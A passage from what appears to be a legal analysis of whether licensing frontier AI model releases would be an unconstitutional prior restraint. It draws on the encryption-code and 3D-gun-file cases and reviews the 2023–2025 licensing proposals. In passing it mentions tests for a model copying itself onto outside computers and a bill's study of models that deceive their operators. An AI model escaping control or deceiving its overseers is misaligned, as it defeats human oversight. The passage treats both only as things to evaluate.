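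Applying *Freedman*, she found that the 90-day limit meant little because officials could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and the internal appeal had no firm limit either. The ban on court review also violated *Freedman*. Even if the rules had allowed review, she added, it would probably have been meaningless because judges would have had no definite standard to apply. These failures decided the case, so she did not decide whether the government also had to start the lawsuit and bear the burden of proof.

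An AI statute that copied these rules would have the same faults. But the government never argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the country. An AI agency would almost certainly argue that about a dangerous model, and Fletcher's reasoning does not cover it. She also left open whether the rules were content-based or content-neutral. That question matters more now because the Supreme Court relaxed the *Freedman* requirements for content-neutral permits in *Thomas* in 2002.

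Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics such as Bernstein sometimes use source code to express ideas, but he saw it mainly as a tool for building an encryption machine. In his view, most people who obtain it "do not want to talk about the source code" but want to protect their messages. The rules also covered encryption hardware but not printed articles, which suggested to him that the government was targeting the code's function. He would have rejected the facial challenge and let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher but thought Nelson had a point, and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

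Under Nelson's approach, a university group that releases a small model for study might win where a company releasing a frontier model would lose, because most of the company's users would run the model without examining it. However, Nelson's reasoning fits Snuffle better than it fits a language model. He wrote that the functional side of encryption code "contains no expression", but a language model's main function is to produce text that people read.

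### Object code, the withdrawn opinion and the end of the case

Mark and Scher incorrectly write both that the Ninth Circuit found object code unprotected and that the government withdrew the case before the Supreme Court could consider it.

Fletcher wrote in a footnote that "we express no opinion" on whether object code is expressive enough for the prior restraint rule to apply. Snuffle did not involve object code, and nobody had given the court evidence about how cryptographers used it. Weights resemble object code in that people need software to make sense of them. Neither a developer who wants protection for weights nor the government can therefore cite *Bernstein* as a holding in their favour.

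Patel's order covered object code because it barred the government from applying the rules to Bernstein's publication of encryption software of any kind. The government asked the appeals court to narrow the order. Fletcher agreed that the Commerce Department would probably have controlled object code separately if it had known it could not license source code. But the regulations treated all software together, and she declined to rewrite them line by line. Her reason concerned drafting and does not show that object code is speech. Legislators drafting an AI bill could avoid this problem by putting weights, training code, research papers and hosted services in separate provisions, so that a court could strike down one and leave the others.

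The panel's opinion stood for less than five months. On September 30, 1999, a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel. Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, ordered the opinion withdrawn but did not say that Fletcher was wrong.

The rehearing never took place. In January 2000 the Commerce Department changed its rules so that people could post publicly available encryption source code without a licence if they notified the government. The appeals court sent the case back to the trial court that April. Bernstein challenged the revised rules in a new complaint in 2002, but in July 2003 the trial court ruled for the government because he had not shown enough of a threat to himself to have standing to sue. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* covers this last stage.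 Bernstein got most of what he wanted in practice, but the case set no binding precedent. An AI agency that expected to lose could also relax its rules before an appeals court decided the case.

### *Karn* and *Junger*

Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department about exporting *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of many encryption programs. The department let him export the book but required a licence for a disk with the same programs. It explained that each program on the disk had its own file, which a user could easily turn into working software. When Karn cited the Justice Department's opinions, the State Department replied that those opinions dealt with technical data, while it required a licence for the disk because the software "can function to encrypt communications".

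In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), Charles Richey, a federal trial judge in Washington, dismissed the suit. He assumed that the First Amendment protected the code, but held that the controls were content-neutral because the government cared about what the disk could do. He applied intermediate scrutiny and declined to second-guess the president's judgment that the spread of encryption would harm national security. An appeals court returned the case to him in 1997 because the Commerce Department had taken over the licensing. The government then argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* that the appeals court had neither vacated nor reversed his constitutional ruling.

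Richey mainly asked whether the government had a good enough reason to restrict the disk, while Fletcher mainly asked whether it could do so through a licence with no real standards. Even if Richey was right that the controls were content-neutral, they would be hard to defend under *Thomas*, which still requires definite grounds for refusal and access to a court.

Schneier's book helped the government in *Karn* by showing that officials would allow the same ideas to be exported in another form. An AI agency could make a similar point by exempting papers about a model while licensing its weights. But nobody could type a frontier model into a computer from a printed copy, as readers could with Schneier's programs. At 5,000 numbers to a page, a trillion weights would fill 200 million pages. Requiring a licence for the file would therefore leave the developer no other practical way to circulate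 the model. *Karn* helps the government less with hosted access, where the user receives text but not the software.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Commerce Department let him export his textbook but not the programs. A trial judge ruled for the government in 1998, partly because most people who receive such code want it for what it does. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, reversed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It held that the First Amendment protects source code as a means of exchanging ideas about programming, and compared it to a musical score, which most of the public can't read either. The court considered the code's function relevant at the next step, where the government had to satisfy intermediate scrutiny. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export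 rules passed.

*Junger* gives good protection to the code that trains or runs a model. It gives less to weights, because programmers do not write or read them as they do source code. Even if a court held that *Junger* covers weights, it would apply only intermediate scrutiny to a licensing requirement unless it found another reason to be stricter.

The Second Circuit, which includes New York, went further on machine-readable code in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). A website had posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The court presumed that the First Amendment covers both source code and object code when one programmer sends it to another, because a trained person can get information from either. It still upheld the ban on distributing the program because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs. Researchers who exchange weights to study how models work could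 rely on *Corley*, but the government could also cite it to defend a restriction aimed at what the weights do when run.

### Files for printing guns

The next major dispute over licences for posting files concerned guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files with instructions for 3D-printing a plastic pistol, the Liberator. In 2013 the State Department told the company to take them down until officials decided whether the files needed an export licence. That decision took about two years, and the company sued in 2015.

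In *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* (2016), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused by two votes to one to let the company publish the files while the case continued. The majority reasoned that once published, the files would stay online for good even if the company later lost, whereas waiting would only delay publication if it won. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech or whether the company would probably win. Judge Edith Jones objected that it had skipped the constitutional question. In her view, the government was using an export law to impose a prior restraint on lawful, unclassified information, without the procedures that *Freedman* requires. The company's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2017) called the rules a "prior restraint on pure speech", but the Supreme Court declined to take the case.

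The majority's reasoning would be very useful to a government trying to block an open-weight release, because weights are just as hard to recall as gun files. Its weakness, as Jones pointed out, is that if irreversibility is enough to keep a temporary restraint in place, the government can restrain a speaker who may turn out to be right for years without proving anything. The majority's reasoning is much weaker when applied to hosted access, because a developer can switch off the service if the government later wins.

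The State Department agreed in a 2018 settlement to let the company publish, but several states sued to stop it. That July, New Jersey's attorney general threatened the company with legal action. The state then made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun, unless the recipient had a gun manufacturer's licence. *Is Code Protected Speech?*, a law journal article, follows the dispute from the settlement to the ruling of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey.

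In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Cheryl Krause wrote for a unanimous panel that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code. She criticised *Junger*'s comparison with music because a score has no use apart from expression, while some code does. Anyone claiming protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Courts should consider the code's technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the purpose, and what, if anything, the code conveys.

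The company lost because its complaint did not supply those facts. It listed file types and said that every file had technical, artistic and political value "in the abstract". It also called the files "mere information stores" that do not run by themselves. Krause could not tell what each file did or even which ones the law covered. The trial judge had invited the company to add detail, but it refused.

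A developer defending an open-weight release could say the same about weights, which do nothing until someone loads them into other software. After Krause's ruling, that argument will not be enough in the Third Circuit. The developer would have a stronger case by showing how researchers examine and alter published weights, what they learn from them, and how ordinary users get the model to write. The government would reply that most people run the file without looking inside. It would also compare the model to the aeronautical charts Krause discussed, which courts treat as products because pilots rely on them as tools. The government could also cite her remark that laws against distributing viruses or ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional, which would help most with models that carry out cyberattacks themselves.

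Her test matters less for hosted access, because the customer receives answers rather than code. The case also provides little guidance on licensing procedure, because New Jersey had not appointed an official to approve each file and neither court reached the prior restraint claim.

Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) judged that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code. That is true in courts that had never recognised any protection for code, but developers had usually argued for stronger protection than a test that each file must pass. In April 2026, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case (Knapp, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, 2026).

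In August, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation (2026), a gun rights group that had joined the suit, asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". They argue that the appeals courts now disagree. New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the Court requested a response and the state filed one on November 25, according to the Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). By early December, the justices had not said whether they would hear the case. If they do, they could settle much of the argument about model weights before any court considers an AI licence.

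### What binds a court today

No appeals court decision now in force holds that requiring a licence to publish software is an unconstitutional prior restraint. Fletcher's opinion came closest to establishing this, and other judges may still find it persuasive, but it is not binding, even in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. When EFF objected to the government's 2026 export order on Anthropic's models, it wrote that the encryption cases had helped establish that "code is speech", which is too broad as a description of binding law.

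| Court or office | Where its rulings bind | What is in force |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | Everywhere | No ruling on whether code or weights are speech |
| Second Circuit | New York, Connecticut, Vermont | *Corley*: code that programmers exchange is presumptively covered, including object code, but a law aimed at its function faces intermediate scrutiny |
| Third Circuit | New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware, U.S. Virgin Islands | Krause's test: the person claiming protection must show an expressive use |
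| Fifth Circuit | Texas, Louisiana, Mississippi | The 2016 ruling: a judge may refuse temporary relief because publication is irreversible, without deciding whether the files are speech |
| Sixth Circuit | Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky, Tennessee | *Junger*: source code is protected, with intermediate scrutiny for rules aimed at its function |
| Ninth Circuit | California and other western states | Nothing from *Bernstein*, because the court withdrew the opinion |
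| Federal trial court in Washington, D.C. | No other judge | *Karn*: persuasive authority for treating export controls on software as content-neutral |
| Office of Legal Counsel | No court | The opinions of 1978, 1981 and 1984, as legal advice to the executive branch |

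## How the licensing proposals of 2023 to 2025 would fare

Between May 2023 and September 2025, a chief executive, a group of researchers, an advocacy organisation and several senators proposed federal control over the release of frontier models. None of their proposals became law, but they show which safeguards drafters include or overlook. Only some are detailed enough to test properly. The 2023 proposals contain almost nothing on grounds for refusal, deadlines or judicial review.

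### Testimony, a research paper and a one-page framework

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent audits and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself onto outside computers.

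How such a licence fared in court would depend on which capabilities triggered it. A test of whether a model can copy itself measures what the model does without a human reader, so it resembles the cyberattack test that might pass under *Thomas*. But Altman also suggested a threshold for models that can persuade people or influence their beliefs. A licence based on that ability would be about the hardest kind to defend, because it would let officials hold back speech for being persuasive.

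Altman later turned against the idea, saying at another Senate hearing in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules in June 2026. It includes a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to *Markup*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (Khan, 2026).

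*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) had meanwhile described licensing in more detail. Under its proposal, a developer would get and keep a deployment licence by demonstrating compliance with a set of safety standards. The paper suggested that a development licence might be useful too, because someone could steal a model before its release, or a company could use it internally without ever releasing it. That licence could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each training run.

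The development licence would be easier to defend, since a check on a company's security has nothing to do with what its model writes. The deployment licence would put the burden of proof on the developer, which *Freedman* forbids if refusals depend on content. In its defence, a government lawyer could point out that Anderljung and colleagues want tests that depend as little as possible on the evaluator's judgment, and that they would call a capability dangerous only if the model significantly increases the risk over what people could do without it. But their examples of dangerous capabilities include persuading someone to commit a crime, which would help the developer's lawyer. They also want the deployment decision to take account of a model's benefits as well as its risks, which would require an official to decide how much the speech is worth.

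The paper argued that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities and could be excessive for the models of 2023. It expressly left open which agency should handle licensing, and it set no deadlines or appeal procedure. Congress has not enacted either licence.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee where Altman had testified, published a one-page framework for an AI law. Under the framework, an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting.

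These conditions concern the company's practices more than any particular model's answers. If a statute imposed only these conditions, a court might treat the licence like Dallas's check of a business's general qualifications, and Justice O'Connor's opinion would let the government leave it to the applicant to sue. But "testing before deployment" could also mean that each model has to pass a test, which would bring back the problems of a content-based licence. It is unclear from the one-page plan which the senators meant. They never turned it into a bill, and when they worked together on the subject again in 2025, they chose compulsory testing.

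### The Center for AI Policy's four permits

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, went much further and drafted a complete statute, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. In *Model Legislation* (2024), it invited congressional offices to use all or part of the draft. Zvi Mowshowitz's mostly sympathetic commentary, *RTFB*, goes through the draft section by section and quotes the disputed clauses.

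A new agency would sort models into tiers. At first, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁴ operations would face no restrictions. The developer of a larger model would have to register its training plan and test the model every month. If the model scored 80% on any of certain benchmarks, the developer would have to report the result and stop training. A model at or very near the frontier, or with a capability that could pose major security risks, would count as "high-concern". Its developer would need separate permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment, and a new permit after any substantial change.

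The hardware permit is the safest of the four, because it resembles the building permit in *Lakewood*. The permits for weights and deployment restrain publication directly. A deployment permit would also cover only a specific set of users, so a developer would have to apply again to reach a substantially different public. The government would be approving the readers as well as the work. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that merely made readers return a card before the post office would deliver foreign propaganda.

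Under the draft's procedure, a panel of three officials, drawn at random, would decide each application within 60 days with help from private technical evaluators. A rejected applicant could go to an appeal board for a fresh review, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz objects that this gives companies several chances, when the priority should be never to approve a dangerous model by mistake. When a permit restrains speech, the Supreme Court's first concern is that speech will be wrongly blocked, and the draft does not meet the Court's rules. Sixty days is longer than Chicago took to get a film into court, and the applicant has to bring the lawsuit. The draft even allows for the possibility that the agency would lack the capacity to decide on time.

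Section 8(f), on scoring, is the clause most likely to fail. Officials would score applications partly on the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its safety plans. Mowshowitz concludes that a company would not be entitled to a permit merely for following the rules, and he imagines officials using the clause against Elon Musk. This is very close to the danger in *Lakewood*, where the mayor could judge publishers by what they had already printed. The clause would probably fail even if a court found the permits content-neutral, because *Thomas* also requires definite grounds for refusal and "reputation" is open-ended. A bill could still count a company's record against it by listing specific past safety violations, just as Chicago could turn away an applicant who had damaged park property and not paid for it.

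Other clauses would make the statute harder to uphold. Courts often uphold a broad law by reading it narrowly, but the drafters directed that this one "shall be interpreted broadly". They were worried about a different line of cases, in which the Supreme Court has refused to find sweeping regulatory powers in general language. Their wording helps to show that Congress authorised the agency to act, but also that few definite standards bind the agency.

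Another clause would make it very hard to challenge the agency in court when it makes its definitions or scoring stricter. A court could not weaken or set aside such a rule without "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. But a judge could hold that no agency has authority to violate the Constitution, and the clause would then have little effect in a First Amendment case.

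The drafters also wanted courts to amend any unconstitutional part of the Act instead of striking it out. Critics ridiculed this, though Mowshowitz thinks it is good law. *Thirty-Seven Photographs* offers some precedent, because Justice White wrote deadlines into the customs law in that case. But White only had to choose the number of days, while a judge who replaced "reputation" with a lawful standard would be making AI policy.

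The emergency powers caused the loudest dispute. Neil Chilson, a critic of AI regulation, wrote in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that the agency's head could shut down the frontier industry for six months on his own authority. Green-Lowe, the center's director, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval. Even two months is a long time for an official to silence speakers without going to court, and a general shutdown would stop developers whose models had shown no danger.

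Chilson also wrote that open-source projects would have to check that every user had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Mowshowitz describes the open-source provisions more mildly, as considerations that officials would weigh and that would not lead to automatic refusal. He still expects any open-weight model in the high-concern tier to be refused, because its developer cannot monitor users, shut the model down or prevent later changes. A court would ask why Congress had promised fair consideration to applicants who could hardly ever succeed.

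Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the draft an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Mowshowitz dismissed this as crying wolf. Duffield was closer to the law on the deployment permit and the scoring, but his verdict is too broad for the hardware permit. The draft had no sponsor in Congress when it appeared or when Chilson wrote. The Center for AI Policy later published a successor, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, with deployment permits and independent auditors.

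### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in December 2024. It grew out of the group's earlier framework, according to Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*. Of the bills that members of Congress introduced in these years, the bill comes closest to a true release licence. A new Commerce Department office, led by an under secretary, would review models before deployment and could forbid their release.

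The bill covers a model if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the model is either general-purpose or "designed to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry" or a few other fields. For a specialised model, the subject of its output decides whether the developer has to go through the review. A model of the same size built only to forecast the weather would be exempt. Part of the trigger is therefore content-based before any review begins.

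The definition also mistakenly covers only a model that "is accessible to users in the United States", which, read literally, excludes a model awaiting release. A court would probably read the words to include models that will become accessible, but such a mistake is more serious in a law with prison sentences.

The company would run an evaluation designed by the office and send in the results with a notice. The under secretary could then open a review. He or she would have 90 days from the "acceptance" of the notice to finish it and five more to announce the result, but the bill sets no deadline for accepting a notice. Officials would use standard rubrics to decide whether the company had done enough to prevent outputs that pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. If they found those risks to national security "insufficiently mitigated", the under secretary could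 prohibit deployment.

Parts of the bill are carefully drafted. The evaluation could not cover any other risk, which would keep officials from judging a model's politics, and the office would have to explain a refusal. But the rubrics test for "sufficient safeguards", and the bill lets the office decide what is sufficient. The under secretary also "may" prohibit a model that fails, so two companies with equally risky models could get different answers. Justice Scalia said in *Thomas* that favouring some speakers in this way would be unconstitutional.

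The drafters defined every risk through a model's "outputs" and so gave up their best argument for intermediate scrutiny. The Romney bill applies the same standard to testing whether a model carries out cyberattacks by itself and testing whether it explains how to make a nerve agent, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny to the whole standard.

The bill's baseline for measuring risk would weaken its claim to narrow tailoring under strict scrutiny. The office would have to measure how far a model raises the risk above what a person could do "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model", which leaves every other frontier model out of the comparison. If anyone could already download an equally capable model from abroad, the new one would still appear to add the full danger. Justice White's doubt about suppressing papers that many people already had would apply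 directly.

The bill's findings that advanced models "could one day be leveraged" by terrorists and have "the potential to be misused" are also weak evidence. Justice Brennan objected to this sort of language in the Pentagon Papers case. Congress would need findings about tests and results, which were harder to obtain in 2024.

The bill also does not expressly require a company to wait for the review to finish before releasing a model. Its only express ban covers a model that the under secretary has already prohibited, so a company that had run the evaluation and sent its notice could apparently release the model the next day. This satisfies the concern in *Freedman* about delay, and it might work for hosted access, since the company could switch the model off later. For open weights, it defeats the purpose of the review. The department could try to close the gap through its power to set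 timelines by regulation. The 90-day period would then become a restraint on every model under review, and the bill sets no consequence for missing the deadline.

Section 5(e), which lets the under secretary prohibit a release without going to court, is the clause most likely to fail. The company may request a second review, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has another 90 days to confirm or change the decision "as the Secretary considers appropriate". The time allowed for all the internal steps totals 280 days, not counting the company's own preparation. The bill has no provision for the company to ask a judge to review the decision. It lets the attorney general go to court to enforce the Act, but by then the office has already imposed the restraint.

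General administrative law would probably let the company sue anyway, but the company would have to show that the office had acted unreasonably. For a content-based refusal, *Freedman* requires the government to go to court and bear the burden of proof, and even a generous reading of section 5(e) does not require that. By contrast, Representative Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a 2026 House bill that would make restrictions expire and require the government to justify them.

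The penalties would deter most companies from testing the law by breaking it. Knowingly deploying a prohibited model carries up to ten years in prison, and other violations carry fines of up to $1 million a day. The duties also apply to developers far smaller than OpenAI, because anyone who fine-tunes a covered model, meaning trains it a little further for a new purpose, counts as its developer. A student who downloaded and fine-tuned such a model would have to run the federal evaluation and notify the office before posting the result.

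If a court struck down only section 5(e), the testing, notification and security duties could remain, leaving a law much milder than a licence. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists only one action on the bill, its introduction on December 19, 2024. The bill expired when that Congress ended two weeks later, so no court had to decide the question.

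### Compulsory testing in the 2025 Hawley bill

Hawley and Blumenthal took a different approach in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which they introduced in the U.S. Senate that September. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. On request, they would also have to give the department whatever it needed for the programme, which could include code, training data and weights. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation.

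Under the bill, no official would approve or reject anything, and a bad test result would not block a release. The trigger does not depend on what a model can output. On these points the bill is easier to defend than Romney's. Whether it is still a prior restraint depends on the meaning of "participate", which the bill does not define.

If a developer can participate just by enrolling and answering requests, the bill mostly imposes a duty to cooperate, and the developer still decides when to release its model. If participation means completing the tests, the department controls the release date. The bill sets no deadline for testing, so officials could hold back a model indefinitely by not scheduling its tests, much as Dallas could withhold a licence by not sending an inspector. A court that wanted to save the law would choose the first reading. Even under that reading, the department could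 delay a launch by asking for more material just beforehand, because a developer that disputed the request would have to release the model at its own risk.

Section 4(b), which bans deployment without compliance, is therefore the clause most likely to fail. It also has a practical fault, because the bill gives the department 90 days to set up the programme but does not postpone the ban until then. Read literally, it would forbid companies to offer covered models before there was a programme for them to join.

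The demand for weights would bring a separate challenge. A company could argue that the government was making it give up its most valuable secret as a condition of speaking. The demand is a much heavier burden than the summary of training data that xAI objected to in California, and the bill has no rules on how the department must protect the files.

The bill's sponsors were thinking about a licence, although the bill would not create one. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan that recommends "licensing requirements", among other things. The testing would collect data on a very wide range of dangers, from models that deceive their operators to a "significant erosion" of healthy labour markets. Most of these categories would be far too vague as grounds for refusing a licence, though they do little constitutional harm while they only guide research.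 Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly turn into active regulation. That is a political prediction, and a judge would have to rule on the scheme Congress had passed.

The bill went to the Senate commerce committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no later action. Its main ideas may continue in a 2026 draft from Senator Blackburn, which includes a title whose section headings match the bill's.

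### California's ban without a licensor

California's SB 1047 shows that a legislature can forbid dangerous releases without requiring government approval before each release. The final 2024 text covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. A developer could not make such a model available if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The developer judged the risk itself, and the state attorney general could sue if it judged wrongly.

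This arrangement avoids most of the *Freedman* problems. The developer is free to release the model if officials say nothing, and the state has to sue and prove its case. The vague standard is also less of a problem than it would be in a licence, because no official applies it in advance and courts routinely decide what is reasonable in negligence cases. A cautious company might still hold back a lawful model for fear of being sued. And because the harm could come from what a model explains to people, the ban itself might have to pass strict scrutiny.

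The rule against prior restraint would apply again if the attorney general asked a judge to stop a release before any harm occurred. Its heavy presumption of unconstitutionality would cover only that injunction, and every other developer would remain free to publish.

Chilson argued that SB 1047 made developers "prove a negative to a hostile regulator". He was attacking an earlier version of the bill, which would have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers' risk assessments, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Legislators removed the division in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people would use them. He then convened a group of experts, who produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).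 The bill that followed, SB 53, relies on transparency, and a committee analysis for the California Assembly (2025) describes it as "much narrower than its predecessor".

### The proposals side by side

In this table, "not stated" means that the proposal has no rule on the point.

| | Altman's testimony (2023) | Anderljung and colleagues (2023) | Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Center for AI Policy's draft (2024) | Romney bill (2024) | Hawley bill (2025) | SB 1047, final text (2024) |
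|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Capabilities above a certain scale | Wide deployment of a frontier model, possibly development too | Sophisticated general-purpose models and high-risk uses | Dangerous capabilities, or a place at or near the frontier | Over 10²⁶ operations, and general-purpose or built for listed subjects | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million |
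| **Who decides** | A new agency | A government authority, not specified | An independent oversight body | Random panels of three officials | An under secretary of commerce | Nobody approves; the Energy Department tests | The developer, then a court |
| **Standard** | Safety standards, not yet written | Safety standards, partly outlined | Safety programmes at the company | Scores, partly for reputation | "Insufficiently mitigated" risks of five kinds | Participation and handing over material | No "unreasonable risk" of critical harm |
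| **Deadline** | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 60 days | 90 days from acceptance of the notice, plus 5 | Not stated | No approval needed |
| **If officials stay silent** | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Mowshowitz describes no automatic approval | Not stated; release seems lawful after notice | Not stated | Release is lawful if the risk is reasonable |
| **Who must sue** | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The developer | Not stated; in practice the developer | Not stated | The attorney general |
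| **Burden of proof** | Not stated | The developer | Not stated | The developer | Not stated | Not stated | The attorney general |
| **Court review** | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, after an appeal board, with limits on reviewing stricter rules | Not stated; appeal to the Secretary of Commerce | Not stated | An ordinary civil lawsuit |
| **Penalty** | Loss of the licence | Loss of the licence, possibly more | Enforcement by the body and private lawsuits, no amounts | Up to 25 years in prison for the worst offences | Up to 10 years in prison; up to $1 million a day | At least $1 million a day | Up to 10% of the training compute's cost, 30% for repeats |

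All six federal proposals include a penalty, but only the Center for AI Policy's draft expressly lets a rejected developer go to court. The proposals draw mostly on product safety law, where nobody expects the regulator to sue before refusing a product.

### Aircraft, drugs and reactors

Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, calls the borrowed model "approval regulation" and bases a scheme for frontier AI mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Mark and Scher add the examples of drugs and nuclear reactors, and Anderljung and colleagues also mention power generation and banking.

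Reviewing a finished model is the obvious AI counterpart to approving an aircraft's design. The separate approval to manufacture copies has almost no counterpart, because every copy of a weights file is exact, while the developer of a hosted model keeps changing the design. Aviation regulators can also learn from crashes. Mark and Scher note that the Federal Aviation Administration was created in response to the 1956 collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon. They want AI rules before the first disaster, which is reasonable as policy but leaves the government with less evidence to show a judge. Anderljung and colleagues admit that tests for dangerous capabilities are at an early stage.

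Drug regulation appeals to Mark and Scher because officials are involved from an early stage, so fewer dangers surprise them at the end. An AI agency could shorten its final review by getting involved early too. In a January 2022 poll that Anderljung and colleagues cite, 52% of respondents favoured a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does with drugs. But a drug company has to prove that its product is safe, and cannot sell it while the application sits unanswered. Under *Freedman*, when an official is judging speech, the government has the burden of proof and cannot block the speech by leaving the application unanswered.

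Nuclear licensing is the most useful of the three. A power company needs permission to build and operate a reactor, and must include features that prevent accidents. Mark and Scher's equivalents for AI are keeping computers off outside networks and preventing the weights from getting out. Anderljung and colleagues make a similar comparison with the federal programme for dangerous germs and toxins, which registers the people who hold them and inspects how they store them. These checks don't concern a model's answers, so a licence limited to them could probably pass under *Thomas*. But it would govern how a company trains and guards a model, and would give officials no ground for stopping the company from publishing it.

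Mark and Scher expect approval regulation to survive partly because its procedures include legal safeguards. Aviation and drug approval procedures protect applicants from careless or arbitrary decisions, and the Romney bill has similar protections: standard rubrics, a written explanation and an appeal to a cabinet secretary. But none of these protections requires the government to take its case to a judge.

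## When the government controls releases without a licensing law

In 2026 the federal government held back three frontier models, although Congress had passed none of the proposed licensing laws. Officials asked one developer to limit a launch and sent another a letter under an export law. With no licensing statute to review, a court has to ask whether officials persuaded the developer, coerced it or had its consent, and whether any legal power they used covers AI models.

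### Persuasion, coercion and consent

In 1956 Rhode Island created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. The commission had no power to ban or seize anything. It sent a book distributor, Max Silverstein & Sons, at least 35 notices naming paperbacks and magazines that it thought unfit for people under 18. The commission thanked the distributor in advance for cooperating and usually added a reminder that it could recommend obscenity prosecutions. A police officer would then visit to ask what the distributor had done about the listed titles. The distributor stopped selling them and returned the unsold copies.

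Four publishers sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them 8–1 in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice, which Silverstein could ignore. Justice William Brennan answered that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. He treated the notices as an unlawful administrative prior restraint because no judge supervised the commission and it gave the publishers no hearing. He still allowed officials to consult a distributor privately if they genuinely want to help him obey the law.

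The Court applied the same reasoning to a financial regulator in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo was the head of New York's Department of Financial Services. The NRA, a gun rights group, alleged that after a school shooting she told executives of the insurer Lloyd's that she would go easy on unrelated violations if the company stopped insuring gun groups. The Court ruled unanimously that the NRA could sue on these allegations. An official may criticise a group and urge others to avoid it, but may not "convey a threat of adverse government action" to punish or suppress its speech.

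In NRA v. Vullo, Justice Sotomayor approved four questions that the appeals courts had been using to recognise a threat: what words and tone the official chose, whether she had regulatory power over the listener, whether the listener took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. No single answer decides the case, and a threat can be implicit. The NRA won but received no damages, because an appeals court held in 2025 that the law had been too unclear in 2018 to make Vullo pay.

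*Snepp v. United States* (1980) concerned a restriction that the writer had agreed to. When Frank Snepp joined the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), he signed a promise to publish nothing about it without its approval. He later published a book about the agency's work in Vietnam without submitting it for review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. The Supreme Court still took his profits and required him to submit future writings, noting that he had signed voluntarily and had held a position of trust. Three justices dissented and called the remedy a kind of prior restraint. In an earlier CIA case, *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), an appeals court had said that review under such an agreement should take no more than 30 days.

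A government request is persuasion if the developer can refuse and face nothing worse than public criticism. It becomes coercion when the developer has good reason to fear that officials will use their legal powers to punish it for refusing. Consent requires a speaker to accept a restriction in return for something, as Snepp did when he took a job with access to secrets. If all the developer gets is relief from a threat, its agreement is better evidence of coercion than of consent.

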